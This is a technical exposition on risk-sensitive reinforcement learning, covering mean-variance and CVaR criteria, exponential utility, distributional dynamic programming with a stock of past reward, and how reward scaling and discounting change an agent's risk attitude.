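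One repair is to let the agent throw reward away. A return's score is then the highest mean-variance score achievable by discarding some or none of it. At λ = 0.25, an even chance of 0 or 10 has a mean-variance score of −1.25, but discarding 6 of the 10 leaves an even chance of 0 or 4, which scores 1. A better return can never lower the repaired score, because the agent can discard the excess. *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this repair to the rewards at individual time steps.

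### A quadratic utility that depends on the solution

Although the mean-variance criterion is not an expected utility, its best policy always maximizes one. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, start from the fact that Var(G) is the smallest value of E[(G − y)²] over all numbers y, reached when y is the mean. Therefore

E[G] − λ Var(G) = max_y E[G − λ(G − y)²].

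For a fixed y, the right side is an expected utility, so it is linear in the return distribution. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so a mixture of two policies never scores above the better of the two.

Now let π* be the best policy and y* its mean return. For any other policy π,

E_π[G − λ(G − y*)²] ≤ score of π ≤ score of π* = E_π*[G − λ(G − y*)²].

The first inequality holds because y* may not be the best y for π, and the second because π* is the best policy. The equality holds because y* is the mean of π*. So π* also maximizes the expectation of the quadratic utility

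u(G) = (1 + 2λy*)G − λG².

The same argument works for CVaR if the best threshold c replaces y* and the utility is min(G, c). Han, Liu and Yu (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions*, place variance and CVaR in one family of criteria, each of which involves optimizing over an extra number.

This argument covers only the best policy, and the rest of the policy order can differ. In the two-step task at λ = 3, the best policy always returns 1, so y* = 1. The table compares the criterion with the expectation of G − 3(G − 1)², which differs from u only by a constant:

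| Policy for the second reward | Mean-variance score | Expected quadratic utility |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite of the first | 1 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 after a 0; 1 with probability ⅔ after a 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The quadratic utility places the last policy, a mixture of the other two, between them, but the mean-variance criterion places it last.

Being optimal for some expected utility is also a weak recommendation. The vNM axioms do not require utility to increase with reward, and this quadratic utility decreases once G exceeds y* + 1/(2λ). For example, an agent with λ = 0.25 picks a sure 0 over an even chance of 0 or 10. Its y* is then 0, so a return of 10 has utility 10 − 25 = −15.

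To find y*, Xia and Yu alternate between setting y to the mean of the current policy and using dynamic programming to find the best policy for that y, with a running record of reward in the state. The score never falls, but the procedure can stop at a local optimum. In the two-step task at λ = 3, this happens if it starts from the policy of always choosing 1, which has a mean of 1.5. Returns of 1 and 2 are equally far from 1.5, so the agent has no reason to turn down the second reward. The procedure stops with a score of 0.75 and misses the policy that scores 1.

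Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is NP-hard to solve the related problem of deciding whether any policy has at least a given mean and at most a given variance. In their proof, the task has a one-half chance of ending immediately with a return of 0. Otherwise the agent visits n states and chooses in each whether to gain or lose a given whole number. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel, so finding a zero-variance policy means splitting the numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is a standard NP-hard problem. Exact algorithms remain practical when the numbers are small.

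A hard limit on variance can also make it worthwhile to randomize. Suppose one action has mean and variance 0, another has mean and variance 1, and the variance may not exceed ½. An agent that always takes the same action must choose the first, but one that takes the second a quarter of the time has a mean of ¼ and stays within the limit. If variance is penalized instead of limited, randomizing can't beat the better of the two actions, because the objective is convex in the probability of choosing either one.

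*Mean-Variance Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Dynamic Financial Investment* (2020) avoids the search for y* by fixing a quadratic utility aG − ½bG² in advance. If the best policy under this utility has a mean return of at most a/b, where the utility peaks, no other policy has the same mean and a lower variance.

### Standard deviation and other penalties

Standard deviation has the same unit as the return, so a penalty on it grows in proportion when returns are scaled up. With a penalty coefficient κ, an even chance of 0 or x scores (1 − κ)x/2, which is positive for every positive x if κ is below 1.

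A standard-deviation penalty can still rank a sure 0 above a gamble that yields a prize x with probability p and nothing otherwise. This happens whenever the penalty weight κ exceeds √(p/(1 − p)), however large the prize. At p = 1%, a κ of just over 0.1 is enough. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, calls the lack of coherence "a major flaw" of safety margins based on standard deviation.

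| Criterion | Monotone | Translation-invariant | Positively homogeneous | Superadditive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropic, β above 0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mean minus variance penalty | no | yes | no | no |
| Mean minus standard-deviation penalty | no | yes | yes | yes |

The best policy under a standard-deviation penalty with weight κ also maximizes a quadratic utility. If the standard deviation of its return, σ*, is positive, the policy is also optimal under a variance penalty with weight λ = κ/(2σ*), because σ is the minimum of t/2 + σ²/(2t) over t > 0, reached at t = σ.

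Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, compared nine penalties on spread in training. Variance-based penalties made policy updates unstable. Two others performed consistently well: Gini deviation, which is half the average gap between two independent returns, and CVaR deviation, which is the mean minus CVaR. Subtracting λ times the CVaR deviation from the mean gives

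(1 − λ)E[G] + λ · CVaR(G).

For λ between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of two coherent measures, so it is also coherent and never ranks a certain return of 0 above a gamble whose return is never negative.

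## Optimizing the return distribution by tracking past reward

CVaR, variance penalties and most expected utilities depend on more than the mean of the return. To optimize them, an agent usually needs to know how much reward it has already collected, even if it has learned the whole distribution of future reward.

### Learning the distribution of the return

Let Z(s, a) be the random return from taking action a in state s and then following a fixed policy. It satisfies the distributional Bellman equation

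Z(s, a) ≐ R + γZ(S′, A′),

where ≐ means that both sides have the same distribution. The ordinary Bellman equation equates only their means. For example, suppose there is no discounting and an action pays 2, then leads with equal probability to a sure 5 or to a coin flip for 11 or 0. Its return is 7 with probability ½, 13 with probability ¼ and 2 with probability ¼. The ordinary equation keeps only the mean, 7.25.

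The distributional Bellman operator takes a guess at the return distribution for every state and action and uses the right side of the equation to compute a new one. We can measure progress with the Wasserstein distance, which matches the outcomes of two distributions in order from lowest to highest and averages the gaps. The distance between a sure 5 and the flip is ½ · 5 + ½ · 6 = 5.5. Bellemare and colleagues showed that, for a fixed policy, each application of the operator shrinks the largest distance between two guesses, across states and actions, by at least a factor of γ. When γ is below 1, repeated application therefore converges to the true return distributions.

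To improve the policy too, the standard algorithm picks the action with the highest mean return, as the operators in *A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) show. The means still converge under this update, but two estimates of the return distribution do not always get closer together. Suppose one action gives a sure 5.5 and another gives the flip. Their means are equal, so a tiny change in the estimates can switch the chosen action and move the resulting distribution by 5.5.

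An agent that learns the distribution but acts on the mean is still risk-neutral. Even if it has learned that the flip returns 0 half of the time, it prefers the flip to a sure 5. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Castro and Bellemare, 2019) proves that in many settings with tables or linear approximation, distributional learners behave exactly like those that learn only the mean. In practice, learning distributions helps mostly with neural networks, where it seems to make training more stable.

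### What works without memory

An algorithm can also choose actions by a criterion other than the mean return. It works backwards from the end of the task. In each state, it computes the return distribution of every action, picks the action whose distribution scores best on the criterion, and uses that distribution to compute the distributions for earlier states.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, asked which criteria this procedure optimizes exactly in every undiscounted task of fixed length. Among criteria that change continuously with the return distribution, only exponential utility qualifies, with the mean as its limiting case. The proof shows that a suitable criterion needs two properties:

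- *Independence*: mixing two distributions with the same third distribution must not reverse their ranking. The algorithm needs this because it chooses an action in each possible next state separately, and the return distribution then mixes the results.
- *Translation*: adding the same sure amount to two returns must not reverse their ranking. The algorithm needs this because it chooses an action without knowing what the agent has already received.

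By the vNM theorem, a continuous criterion that satisfies Independence ranks distributions by an expected utility. If the criterion also has the translation property, that utility must be linear or exponential. CVaR violates Independence, and square-root utility lacks the translation property. Quantiles such as the median also violate Independence, though the theorem does not cover them because they are not continuous.

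The same two families are also the only smooth utilities that a Markov reward can express in undiscounted tasks. But the theorem of Marthe and colleagues also covers algorithms that store every return distribution perfectly, and it shows that the only utilities these algorithms can optimize exactly are those that Howard and Matheson's recursion could already optimize in 1972.

### Adding a stock to the state

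The translation property is necessary only because the agent does not know its past reward. Bäuerle and Ott removed this limitation for CVaR in 2011 by adding a running record, the stock, to the state. Ávila Pires and colleagues credit them with the method, and note that Kreps had outlined a similar record for undiscounted tasks in 1977. After a reward r, the stock changes from c to

c′ = (c + r)/γ.

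Let c₀ be the starting stock and G₀ the return of the whole task. After t steps, the current stock cₜ and the return still to come, Gₜ, satisfy

cₜ + Gₜ = (c₀ + G₀)/γᵗ.

The agent can therefore judge the whole task by its stock plus its future return. Discounting usually shrinks future rewards. Dividing the stock by γ enlarges past rewards instead, which keeps past and future rewards in the same proportion.

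The designer can set a target for the return by choosing the starting stock. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the designer wants a discounted return of at least 6, with a penalty for each unit of shortfall. The starting stock is then −6 and the utility is f(x) = min(x, 0). The agent first receives a reward of 4 or 0 with equal probability. Either way, it reaches the same state, where it chooses between a certain reward of 5 and a coin flip between 11 and 0.

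| First reward | Stock afterwards | Expected utility of sure 5 | Expected utility of flip | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | 0 | −2 | sure 5 |
| 0 | −12 | −7 | −6.5 | flip |

After a first reward of 4, the sure 5 is enough to reach the target. After a first reward of 0, neither action can reach it, but the flip has an even chance of coming close. The right action depends on the first reward, and the stock is the agent's only record of it.

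This policy also has the highest CVaR at α = 0.5. The worst half of its returns averages 2.75, while no policy that ignores the first reward has a CVaR above 2.5. Because CVaR can be written in threshold form, maximizing it reduces to this shortfall problem when the starting stock is chosen correctly. An algorithm can solve the problem for all starting stocks at once, then search for the best stock.

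The stock also helps an agent stick to its plan. In the earlier coin-toss task, an agent that plans to take the flip after tails switches to the sure 5 if it applies CVaR afresh at that point. At α = 0.5, the best threshold for the original plan is 11, so the agent should start with a stock of −11. After tails, without discounting, the sure 5 leaves a shortfall of 6 and the flip leaves an average shortfall of 5.5, so the agent takes the flip as planned.

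### Which criteria the stock makes solvable

Ávila Pires and colleagues work out when dynamic programming succeeds if the agent applies a criterion to its stock plus its future return. Three conditions matter:

- *Indifference to mixtures*: if one policy's return distribution is at least as good as another's from every state and stock, it is still at least as good when the starting state and stock are random.
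- *Indifference to γ*: multiplying two returns by γ does not reverse their ranking, which is a kind of scale invariance.
- *Lipschitz continuity*: for some constant L, moving a return distribution by a Wasserstein distance of d changes its score by at most L · d.

In tasks of limited length, choosing the best-looking action at each step gives an optimal policy if the criterion is indifferent to both mixtures and γ. For any criterion that lacks either property, there is a task in which this method gives a suboptimal policy. Without discounting, every criterion is indifferent to γ.

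For discounted tasks without a time limit, the guarantee also requires Lipschitz continuity, with constant L. Value iteration updates the estimates for all states in each round. After n rounds, its error is at most Lγⁿ times the largest distance between the initial guess and any policy's true return distribution. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds bring this bound below 1% of its starting value.

Every expected utility satisfies indifference to mixtures. An agent that tracks its past reward in a stock can therefore optimize any expected utility in undiscounted tasks of limited length, whereas an agent without a stock can optimize only linear and exponential utilities.

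| Criterion, applied to stock plus return | Indifferent to mixtures | Indifferent to γ | Lipschitz | Tasks with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | limited length; discounted without limit |
| Mean shortfall below 0 | yes | yes | yes | limited length; discounted without limit |
| Mean distance from 0 | yes | yes | yes | limited length; discounted without limit |
| Mean squared distance from 0 | yes | yes | no | limited length |
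| Probability of exceeding 0 | yes | yes | no | limited length |
| Probability of exceeding a fixed positive number | yes | no | no | limited length, undiscounted |
| Exponential utility | yes | no | no | limited length, undiscounted |
| 1 if the result is certain not to be negative, otherwise 0 | yes | yes | no | limited length |
| CVaR itself | no | yes | yes | none |
| Mean minus variance penalty | no | no | no | none |

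The method was invented for CVaR but has no guarantee when it optimizes CVaR directly. With the stock, CVaR can be optimized only by solving the shortfall problem and searching for a starting stock. Ranking actions by the CVaR of the remaining return leads to the broken plan in the coin-toss task.

The mean-variance criterion gives the simplest example of why indifference to mixtures matters. When variance has weight λ = 3, a sure 1 beats a sure 0. But if the agent faces this choice only half of the time and otherwise gets 0, taking the 1 scores ½ − 3 · ¼ = −0.25, while taking the 0 scores 0. An algorithm that chooses the better action in each state separately will take the 1 and end up with the worse policy.

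To see why indifference to γ matters, suppose γ = 0.5 and the objective is to maximize the probability that the return exceeds 5. The first step gives no reward, and in the second the agent chooses between a sure 8 and an even chance of 20 or 0. With a stock of 0, the agent takes the sure 8 because 8 exceeds 5. Discounted to the start, however, 8 is worth only 4, while 20 is worth 10, so only the gamble can reach the target. The designer can fix this by starting the stock at −5 and maximizing the probability that the stock plus the return exceeds 0. The stock then becomes −10 after the first step, and the agent takes the gamble because 8 is too little to bring the total above 0.

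If the criterion is discontinuous, an agent can put off a task forever. Suppose an agent can collect 0 or 1 at every step, with γ = 0.9, and is judged only by whether its return is above 0, a criterion that jumps at 0. Always collecting 1 gives a return of 10. Waiting one step and then always collecting 1 gives 9, which is just as good by this criterion. So waiting is an optimal action at every step, but an agent that always waits gets a return of 0. Ávila Pires and colleagues found no such failure for continuous criteria that are not Lipschitz, such as squared distance, but left open whether the Lipschitz condition is necessary.

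They also prove that any criterion that is both Lipschitz and indifferent to mixtures is an expected utility. So for discounted tasks without a time limit, their guarantee covers only criteria that a designer could already turn into a reward on the enlarged state. In undiscounted tasks of limited length, it covers a little more, including the criterion that scores 1 only if a negative result is impossible. This criterion is not an expected utility, because it treats a tiny chance of a loss as just as bad as a certain loss. No reward on the enlarged state can express it, but distributional dynamic programming can optimize it.

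An algorithm that keeps return distributions can score the same policy under several criteria without evaluating it again. For any criterion that meets the conditions, it can also combine several policies by following whichever scores best at the current state and stock. The combined policy is at least as good as each of them.

### The DηN agent

Ávila Pires and colleagues tried the method with neural networks by building an agent called DηN (Deep η-Networks, pronounced "din"). They adapted it from QR-DQN, the agent from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017), which represents each return distribution by a fixed number of equally likely values. Unlike QR-DQN, DηN takes the stock as an input alongside the image of the environment and chooses the action with the highest average of f(c + G), both when it acts and when it computes its learning targets. The first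 experiments used grids of 4 by 4 cells. Each training episode began with a random stock, so a single agent learned to handle many targets.

In one grid, the agent could collect rewards of 2 in one corner and −1 in another. The experimenters set eight target discounted returns between −8 and 7 by changing only the starting stock. With γ = 0.997, the average return over 30 training runs was within 0.15 of the target in every case. In another grid, with γ = 0.5, the agent learned to wait before collecting a reward until discounting had reduced it to the target value.

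Two other grids tested attitudes to risk. In the first, a safe exit gave a reward of 1, while the path to an exit with a reward of 3 passed through a cell that gave −2 half of the time. The agent took the safe exit when α was small, and went to the risky exit more often as α increased. Some episodes had a return of 0, which is not optimal for any α. Ávila Pires and colleagues explain that estimation errors can make all actions look equally good, so the agent moves at random. Meanwhile, dividing by γ at every step makes a negative stock more negative, until no future return can make up for it.

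In the second, the agent maximized optimistic CVaR, the average of its best outcomes. Always taking the riskiest path gives the highest possible return, 4.48, one time in eight, and a return of 0 equally often. At small α the agent also reached 4.48 about one time in eight, but it got 0 only about 3% of the time. This improvement was a side effect of how the agent breaks ties. After an early failure, it could no longer reach a return high enough to count toward the average, so all actions tied and it moved at random. These random moves often took it to cells with a sure reward.

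Another experiment shows that the method is sensitive to errors. The DηN agent had to reach an exit quickly while keeping its reward above a limit, with a penalty of 50 per unit of violation. With a limit of −6, it could take the shortest route, which was 3 steps, but it averaged 4.9. Raising the penalty to 500 should not affect an optimal agent, since the shortest route stays within the limit. But DηN slowed to 6.5 steps, probably because the larger penalty magnified small errors in its estimates.

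Ávila Pires and colleagues also trained DηN on the video game Pong, in which each player tries to get a ball past the other's paddle. Instead of winning by as much as possible, the agent had to produce a requested discounted score:

| Requested score | Average score | Average distance from request |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
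| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

The experimenters could not reproduce the results without a technique called stock editing. What happens in Pong does not depend on the stock, so they could take a recorded sequence of play, replace its initial stock with a random number and recalculate the later values. Each recording provided training data for many stocks. They suspect that the agent missed the target of 4 because the data contained too few sequences with such a high score.

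The Pong experiments also shortened the episodes from 30 minutes to 25 seconds. The agent acts 15 times per second, so with γ = 0.997 a point scored after 25 seconds changes the discounted return by only about 0.32, and one scored after a minute by about 0.07. The game was also made deterministic, so the Pong results show control over the return, but only the small grids provide evidence about attitudes to risk.

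### The cost of memory and what approximations give up

In the earlier 20-step task with a reward of 0 or 1 at each step, the undiscounted stock has only 21 possible values. With γ = 0.9, every sequence of rewards gives a different stock, so a table with one entry per stock would be as large as a table with one entry per reward history. The stock is still useful because it is a number, so a neural network can treat nearby stocks alike, though this introduces errors where the best action changes between them. Marthe and colleagues consider that methods that add past reward to the state need much more computation in practice than ordinary dynamic programming.

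Storing the distributions requires another approximation, because the number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose an algorithm represents each distribution by N equally likely values, the task has H steps, and all returns lie in a range of width Δ. Marthe and colleagues prove that when the algorithm evaluates a fixed policy, its Wasserstein error is at most HΔ/(2N). They tested this with N = 1,000 on a chain of 70 steps, each giving a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The bound is 70 · 70/2,000 = 2.45, and the actual error was about half that.

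Errors matter more for criteria that focus on rare outcomes. The corresponding bound for CVaR is 1/α times as large, so at α = 0.1 it is 24.5 on returns that range from 0 to 70, although the actual error was several times smaller. The search for a starting stock also magnifies errors. At α = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the expected shortfall becomes an error of 1 in CVaR.

Some methods use less memory. One by Lim and Malik (2022) tracks the stock during an episode and uses it to choose actions, but learns only one return distribution for each state and action, regardless of the stock. This would be enough in the example with a target of 6, because no decision follows the choice between the sure 5 and the flip. In longer tasks, the future return also depends on how the agent's later actions will depend on the stock, and a single distribution cannot represent that.

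Other agents do not track past reward and apply a criterion such as CVaR only to the learned distribution of future reward. A theorem by Marthe and colleagues implies that such agents are not guaranteed to find the best policy for that criterion. In some experiments, they still learned faster or reached a higher mean return than risk-neutral agents, perhaps because the criterion changed how they explored.

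Another approach adjusts the policy directly, without dynamic programming. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, rank the complete episodes in a batch by total reward and weight each one according to its rank. Giving more weight to low-reward episodes makes the agent work on situations it handles poorly. In simulated robot tasks with randomly placed obstacles, a moderate emphasis on these episodes reduced the penalties from unsafe events and increased total reward. The method needs complete episodes in every batch, and it cannot make up for information missing from the policy's input. If the policy does not observe past reward, the best CVaR it can reach in the example with a target of 6 is still 2.5 instead of 2.75.

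## Scaling the reward, and discounting as scaling

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c also multiplies every return by c. An agent that maximizes expected return behaves as before. Some risk-sensitive agents behave differently, because the units of settings such as β and λ depend on the unit of reward. Discounting has a similar effect, since it multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ.

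### Multiplying every reward by c

Let C(G; β) be the entropic criterion with risk parameter β. Then

C(cG; β) = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βcG)] = c · C(G; cβ).

The c in front multiplies every policy's score, so it doesn't change their ranking. The c next to β can change the ranking, because an agent with parameter β ranks policies under the scaled rewards as an agent with parameter cβ would under the original rewards. *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) calls this property positive quasi-homogeneity.

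At β = 0.1, the agent values the coin flip between 11 and 0 at 4.06, so it takes a sure 5 instead. Dividing all rewards by 10 turns this into a choice between a sure 0.5 and a flip between 1.1 and 0. The agent now values the flip at 0.535, so it gambles. The division has the same effect on its choice as lowering β to 0.01 with the original rewards. The agent switches to the gamble once β falls below about 0.033, so dividing by 4 would have been enough.

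The variance penalty behaves in the same way. Variance grows with the square of c, so

E[cG] − λ Var(cG) = c · (E[G] − cλ Var(G)),

and λ acts as cλ. CVaR and standard deviation grow in proportion to c, so criteria built from them keep their ranking. The table gives the value of the flip in units of reward, which for the square root is the certainty equivalent.

| Criterion | Flip against sure 5 | Flip against sure 0.5, after dividing by 10 |
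|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.5, flip | 0.55, flip |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | 4.06, sure 5 | 0.535, flip |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.05 | 3.99, sure 5 | 0.535, flip |
| Standard-deviation penalty, κ = 0.2 | 4.4, sure 5 | 0.44, sure 0.5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.75 | 3.67, sure 5 | 0.367, sure 0.5 |
| Expected square root | 2.75, sure 5 | 0.275, sure 0.5 |

Luo and colleagues compared nine measures of spread, seven of which grow in proportion to the return. The exceptions are variance and semi-variance, which counts only outcomes below the mean.

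Entropic value at risk, the maximum over positive β of C(G; β) + (1/β) ln α, also avoids this problem. Scaling the reward by c changes the expression to c · [C(G; cβ) + (1/(cβ)) ln α]. Since β ranges over all positive values, so does cβ, and the maximum is c times the original. Hau and colleagues prefer this criterion to the entropic one partly for that reason.

Even with a scale-free criterion, an algorithm can go wrong when rewards are rescaled if it stores a target in units of reward. For example, if rewards are divided by 10 but a CVaR agent's starting stock stays at −6, its target return is still 6, which is equivalent to 60 on the old scale.

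### Which utilities tolerate shifts and which tolerate scaling

The square-root agent makes the same choice after the change of scale, but switches to the flip when 20 is added to both options. The exponential agent is unaffected by the addition but changes its choice when the rewards are scaled. John Pratt's 1964 article on risk aversion explains why by identifying the utilities for which each kind of change leaves the agent's choices unchanged.

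Suppose u is strictly increasing and twice differentiable, and consider all lotteries over returns, including those no policy can produce. Adding any constant to the returns leaves the ranking of these lotteries unchanged only if absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, is constant, which means u is linear or exponential. *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) states the same fact in terms of wealth, noting that among utilities that are not risk-neutral, only the exponential has a risk premium that does not depend on wealth.

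For scaling, u(cx) has to be a positive affine function of u(x). Taking first and second derivatives, dividing and multiplying by −x gives

−cx · u″(cx)/u′(cx) = −x · u″(x)/u′(x).

If this holds for every positive c, the quantity −x · u″(x)/u′(x), called relative risk aversion, is a constant ρ. On positive returns, the solutions are

u(x) = x^(1−ρ)/(1 − ρ), or ln x when ρ = 1.

The square root has ρ = ½ and the square has ρ = −1. If a utility tolerates both shifts and scaling, −u″/u′ and −xu″/u′ must both be constant. This is possible only if −u″/u′ is 0, so u is linear.

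Exponential, power and logarithmic utilities belong to a family economists call hyperbolic absolute risk aversion, in which −u″/u′ is one over a linear function of x. Most members of the family tolerate neither change. For instance, ln(x + 10) has a relative risk aversion of x/(x + 10), which rises with x.

Logarithmic utility is minus infinity at zero, so an agent maximizing it rejects any gamble with a chance of a zero return. A power utility can extend to negative returns if it has the same exponent on both sides of zero, though the weights may differ. For example, the shortfall utility min(x, 0) has exponent 1 and a weight of 0 on gains.

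For discounted tasks, Ávila Pires and colleagues require a utility f to satisfy f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0). This excludes logarithmic utility, because f(0) must be finite. Otherwise the condition is slightly weaker than tolerance of every scaling, since it covers only scaling by γ and its powers. For example, a power function with small ripples that repeat each time c is multiplied by γ would also satisfy it.

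CVaR and a standard-deviation penalty tolerate both shifts and scaling without being linear, but they violate Independence. The tower property is also hard to combine with scale tolerance. The entropic criterion has the tower property, but it tolerates every scale only if cβ = β for every c. This holds only at β = 0, which gives the mean, and in the infinite limits, which give the worst case and the best case.

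The ranking of choices sometimes should change when rewards are scaled. A company may reasonably accept a gamble over $11 but refuse the same gamble over $11 million. Exponential utility can represent this preference, but CVaR at a fixed level and power utility of the amount at stake alone cannot.

### Discounting makes later risks smaller

After t steps, the return of the whole task consists of the discounted reward so far, which the agent knows, and γᵗGₜ, where Gₜ is the return still to come. The shift property removes the known part, and the scaling rule gives

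C(γᵗGₜ; β) = γᵗ · C(Gₜ; βγᵗ).

At step t, the agent therefore acts with risk parameter βγᵗ. Since βγᵗ shrinks towards 0, the agent becomes almost risk-neutral.

Suppose a task never ends and offers the choice between a sure 5 and the flip at every step, with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.1. The flips are independent, so the agent can judge each step separately:

| Step t | Effective β | Value of the flip | Choice |
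|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 4.06 | sure 5 |
| 5 | 0.059 | 4.62 | sure 5 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 4.98 | sure 5 |
| 11 | 0.031 | 5.03 | flip |
| 20 | 0.012 | 5.32 | flip |

The best policy takes the sure 5 at steps 0 to 10 and gambles forever after. Its certainty equivalent is 50.79, compared with 50 for always taking the sure 5 and 47.25 for always gambling. The environment looks the same at every step, but the agent must keep track of the step number to act optimally. A stationary policy, which uses the same rule for choosing actions at every step, cannot make this switch. With γ = 0.99, the switch comes at step 110.

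The plan is also time-inconsistent if the agent restarts its step count. The agent plans to gamble at step 11, but if it then counts that step as the first, with β = 0.1, it takes the sure 5 again.

Zhang and colleagues credit Jaquette with first noticing, in the 1970s, that discounted exponential utility may have no stationary optimal policy. Chung and Sobel developed the theory in 1987. Their Bellman equation, written for certainty equivalents, is

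V(s; β) = maxₐ C(R + γV(S′; γβ); β).

The value at β depends on the value at γβ, which depends on the value at γ²β, and so on. Hau and colleagues show that the agent needs only the current state and time step, as it does without discounting. Zhang and colleagues solve the equation approximately by working backwards through this sequence of risk parameters and give a rule for when to stop. With costs of at most 1 per step, γ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, 54 rounds are enough to bring the error in expected exponential cost below 0.01.

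Exponential utility requires adding only γᵗ to the state, but for other utilities, knowing the time step is not enough. As Ávila Pires and colleagues describe it, the method of Bäuerle and Rieder adds both γᵗ and the discounted reward so far.

For finite tasks, Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, prove that some optimal policy always becomes stationary after a finite number of steps. They give a new proof because they found several steps of an earlier one hard to verify. They also prove that, for any fixed γ below 1, a stationary policy is optimal from the start if β is close enough to 0. In the repeated choice, this holds for β up to about 0.033, where the agent gambles from the first step.

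Fading risk aversion can look alarming when the agent risks permanent harm. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a safe action gives a reward of 0 and a risky action gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of trapping the agent in a state where the reward is −10 forever. With γ = 0.9, a risk-neutral agent takes the risky action, for an expected return of 0.92. An agent with discounted exponential utility and β = 0.11 takes the safe action at first, but switches to the risky one after roughly 40 steps. By then, discounting has reduced the loss from the trap, measured from the start, from about 90 to less than 2.

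### Keeping β fixed, and the best stationary policy

In 1975, Porteus proposed keeping β the same at every step. The Bellman equation then becomes

V(s) = maxₐ C(R + γV(S′); β),

with no second argument to keep track of. An optimal stationary policy exists, and the agent in the trap example always plays safe. Mortensen and Talebi (2025), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, study essentially the same recursion. They argue that applying the criterion at every step discourages an agent from entering dangerous states, though it may be too cautious for some applications.

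The fixed-β recursion no longer measures the exponential utility of the total return, and its value depends on when the agent learns outcomes. Suppose the flip pays out one step from now, with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.1. If the coin lands only at the moment of payment, the flip is worth 0.9 · 4.06 = 3.65. If the agent sees the coin land one step earlier, the flip is worth 3.77, because the criterion then applies to the discounted prize. The agent would give up to 0.12 for early news that it cannot use. CVaR does not have this particular problem, since discounting a prize before or after taking its CVaR gives the same result. The problem also does not arise without discounting, and *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) notes that dynamic programming then does not need positive homogeneity.

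A designer who wants a simple policy may still want the best stationary policy for the exponential utility of the discounted return. Thoppe and colleagues stated a theorem that the fixed-β recursion finds this policy, but the theorem is false. Jensen's inequality shows only that the recursion's value for a stationary policy is never above the policy's true certainty equivalent, and the proof also needs the reverse inequality.

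The repeated choice provides a counterexample at β = 0.05:

| Stationary policy | Fixed-β recursion | True certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Always gamble | 47.5 | 51.0 |

The recursion treats every flip as if it happened at the first step, when the agent is most cautious, so it picks the worse policy. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, which shares three authors with the paper by Thoppe and colleagues, gives the corrected result that the two criteria can rank stationary policies differently.

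It also bounds the loss for tasks that have nonnegative rewards and are certain to end under every stationary policy. If K is the largest expected duration, the optimal value of E[exp(−βG)] under the recursion exceeds that of the best stationary policy by at most K(1 − γ). With K = 20 and γ = 0.99, the gap is at most 0.2. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because both values lie between 0 and 1.

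Both papers study two algorithms that learn the recursion's solution from sampled transitions. One estimates the exponentiated values directly, while the other estimates ordinary values and keeps a faster-moving estimate of the mean inside the logarithm. *Finite-Time Analysis* proves that each algorithm's error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of updates, so halving the error takes about four times as many updates.

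Its experiment uses a grid of 4 by 12 cells with a cliff along one edge. Each step gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −30, and the agent sometimes slips. Risk-neutral learning chose the short route beside the cliff. With a large risk parameter, both algorithms chose more cautious routes farther from the cliff, but the experiment did not test whether they had found the best stationary policy for the true criterion.

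Caution can also greatly increase the number of samples needed for learning. Mortensen and Talebi prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples needed to solve the fixed-β recursion grows in the worst case at least as fast as exp(|β|/(1 − γ)). If rewards lie between 0 and 11 and β = 0.1, rescaling the rewards to between 0 and 1 gives an equivalent β of 1.1. At γ = 0.9, the exponential factor is then e¹¹, or about 60,000.

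### Clipping, normalization and changes of unit

Programmers often rescale rewards to make neural networks easier to train. If β or λ stays fixed, this also changes the agent's attitude to risk, which they may not intend.

The simplest way to scale the reward is to change its unit. If a programmer switches the rewards from dollars to cents and leaves β at 0.01, β rises from 0.01 to 1 per dollar. The agent's value for a coin flip between $100 and nothing then falls from about $38 to 69 cents.

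Running normalization divides rewards by an estimate of the spread of rewards or returns, and updates that estimate during training. The agent's risk attitude shifts as the estimate changes. If the estimate rises from 1 to 10, an agent with β = 0.1 switches from preferring the sure 5 to preferring the flip, although its settings have not changed.

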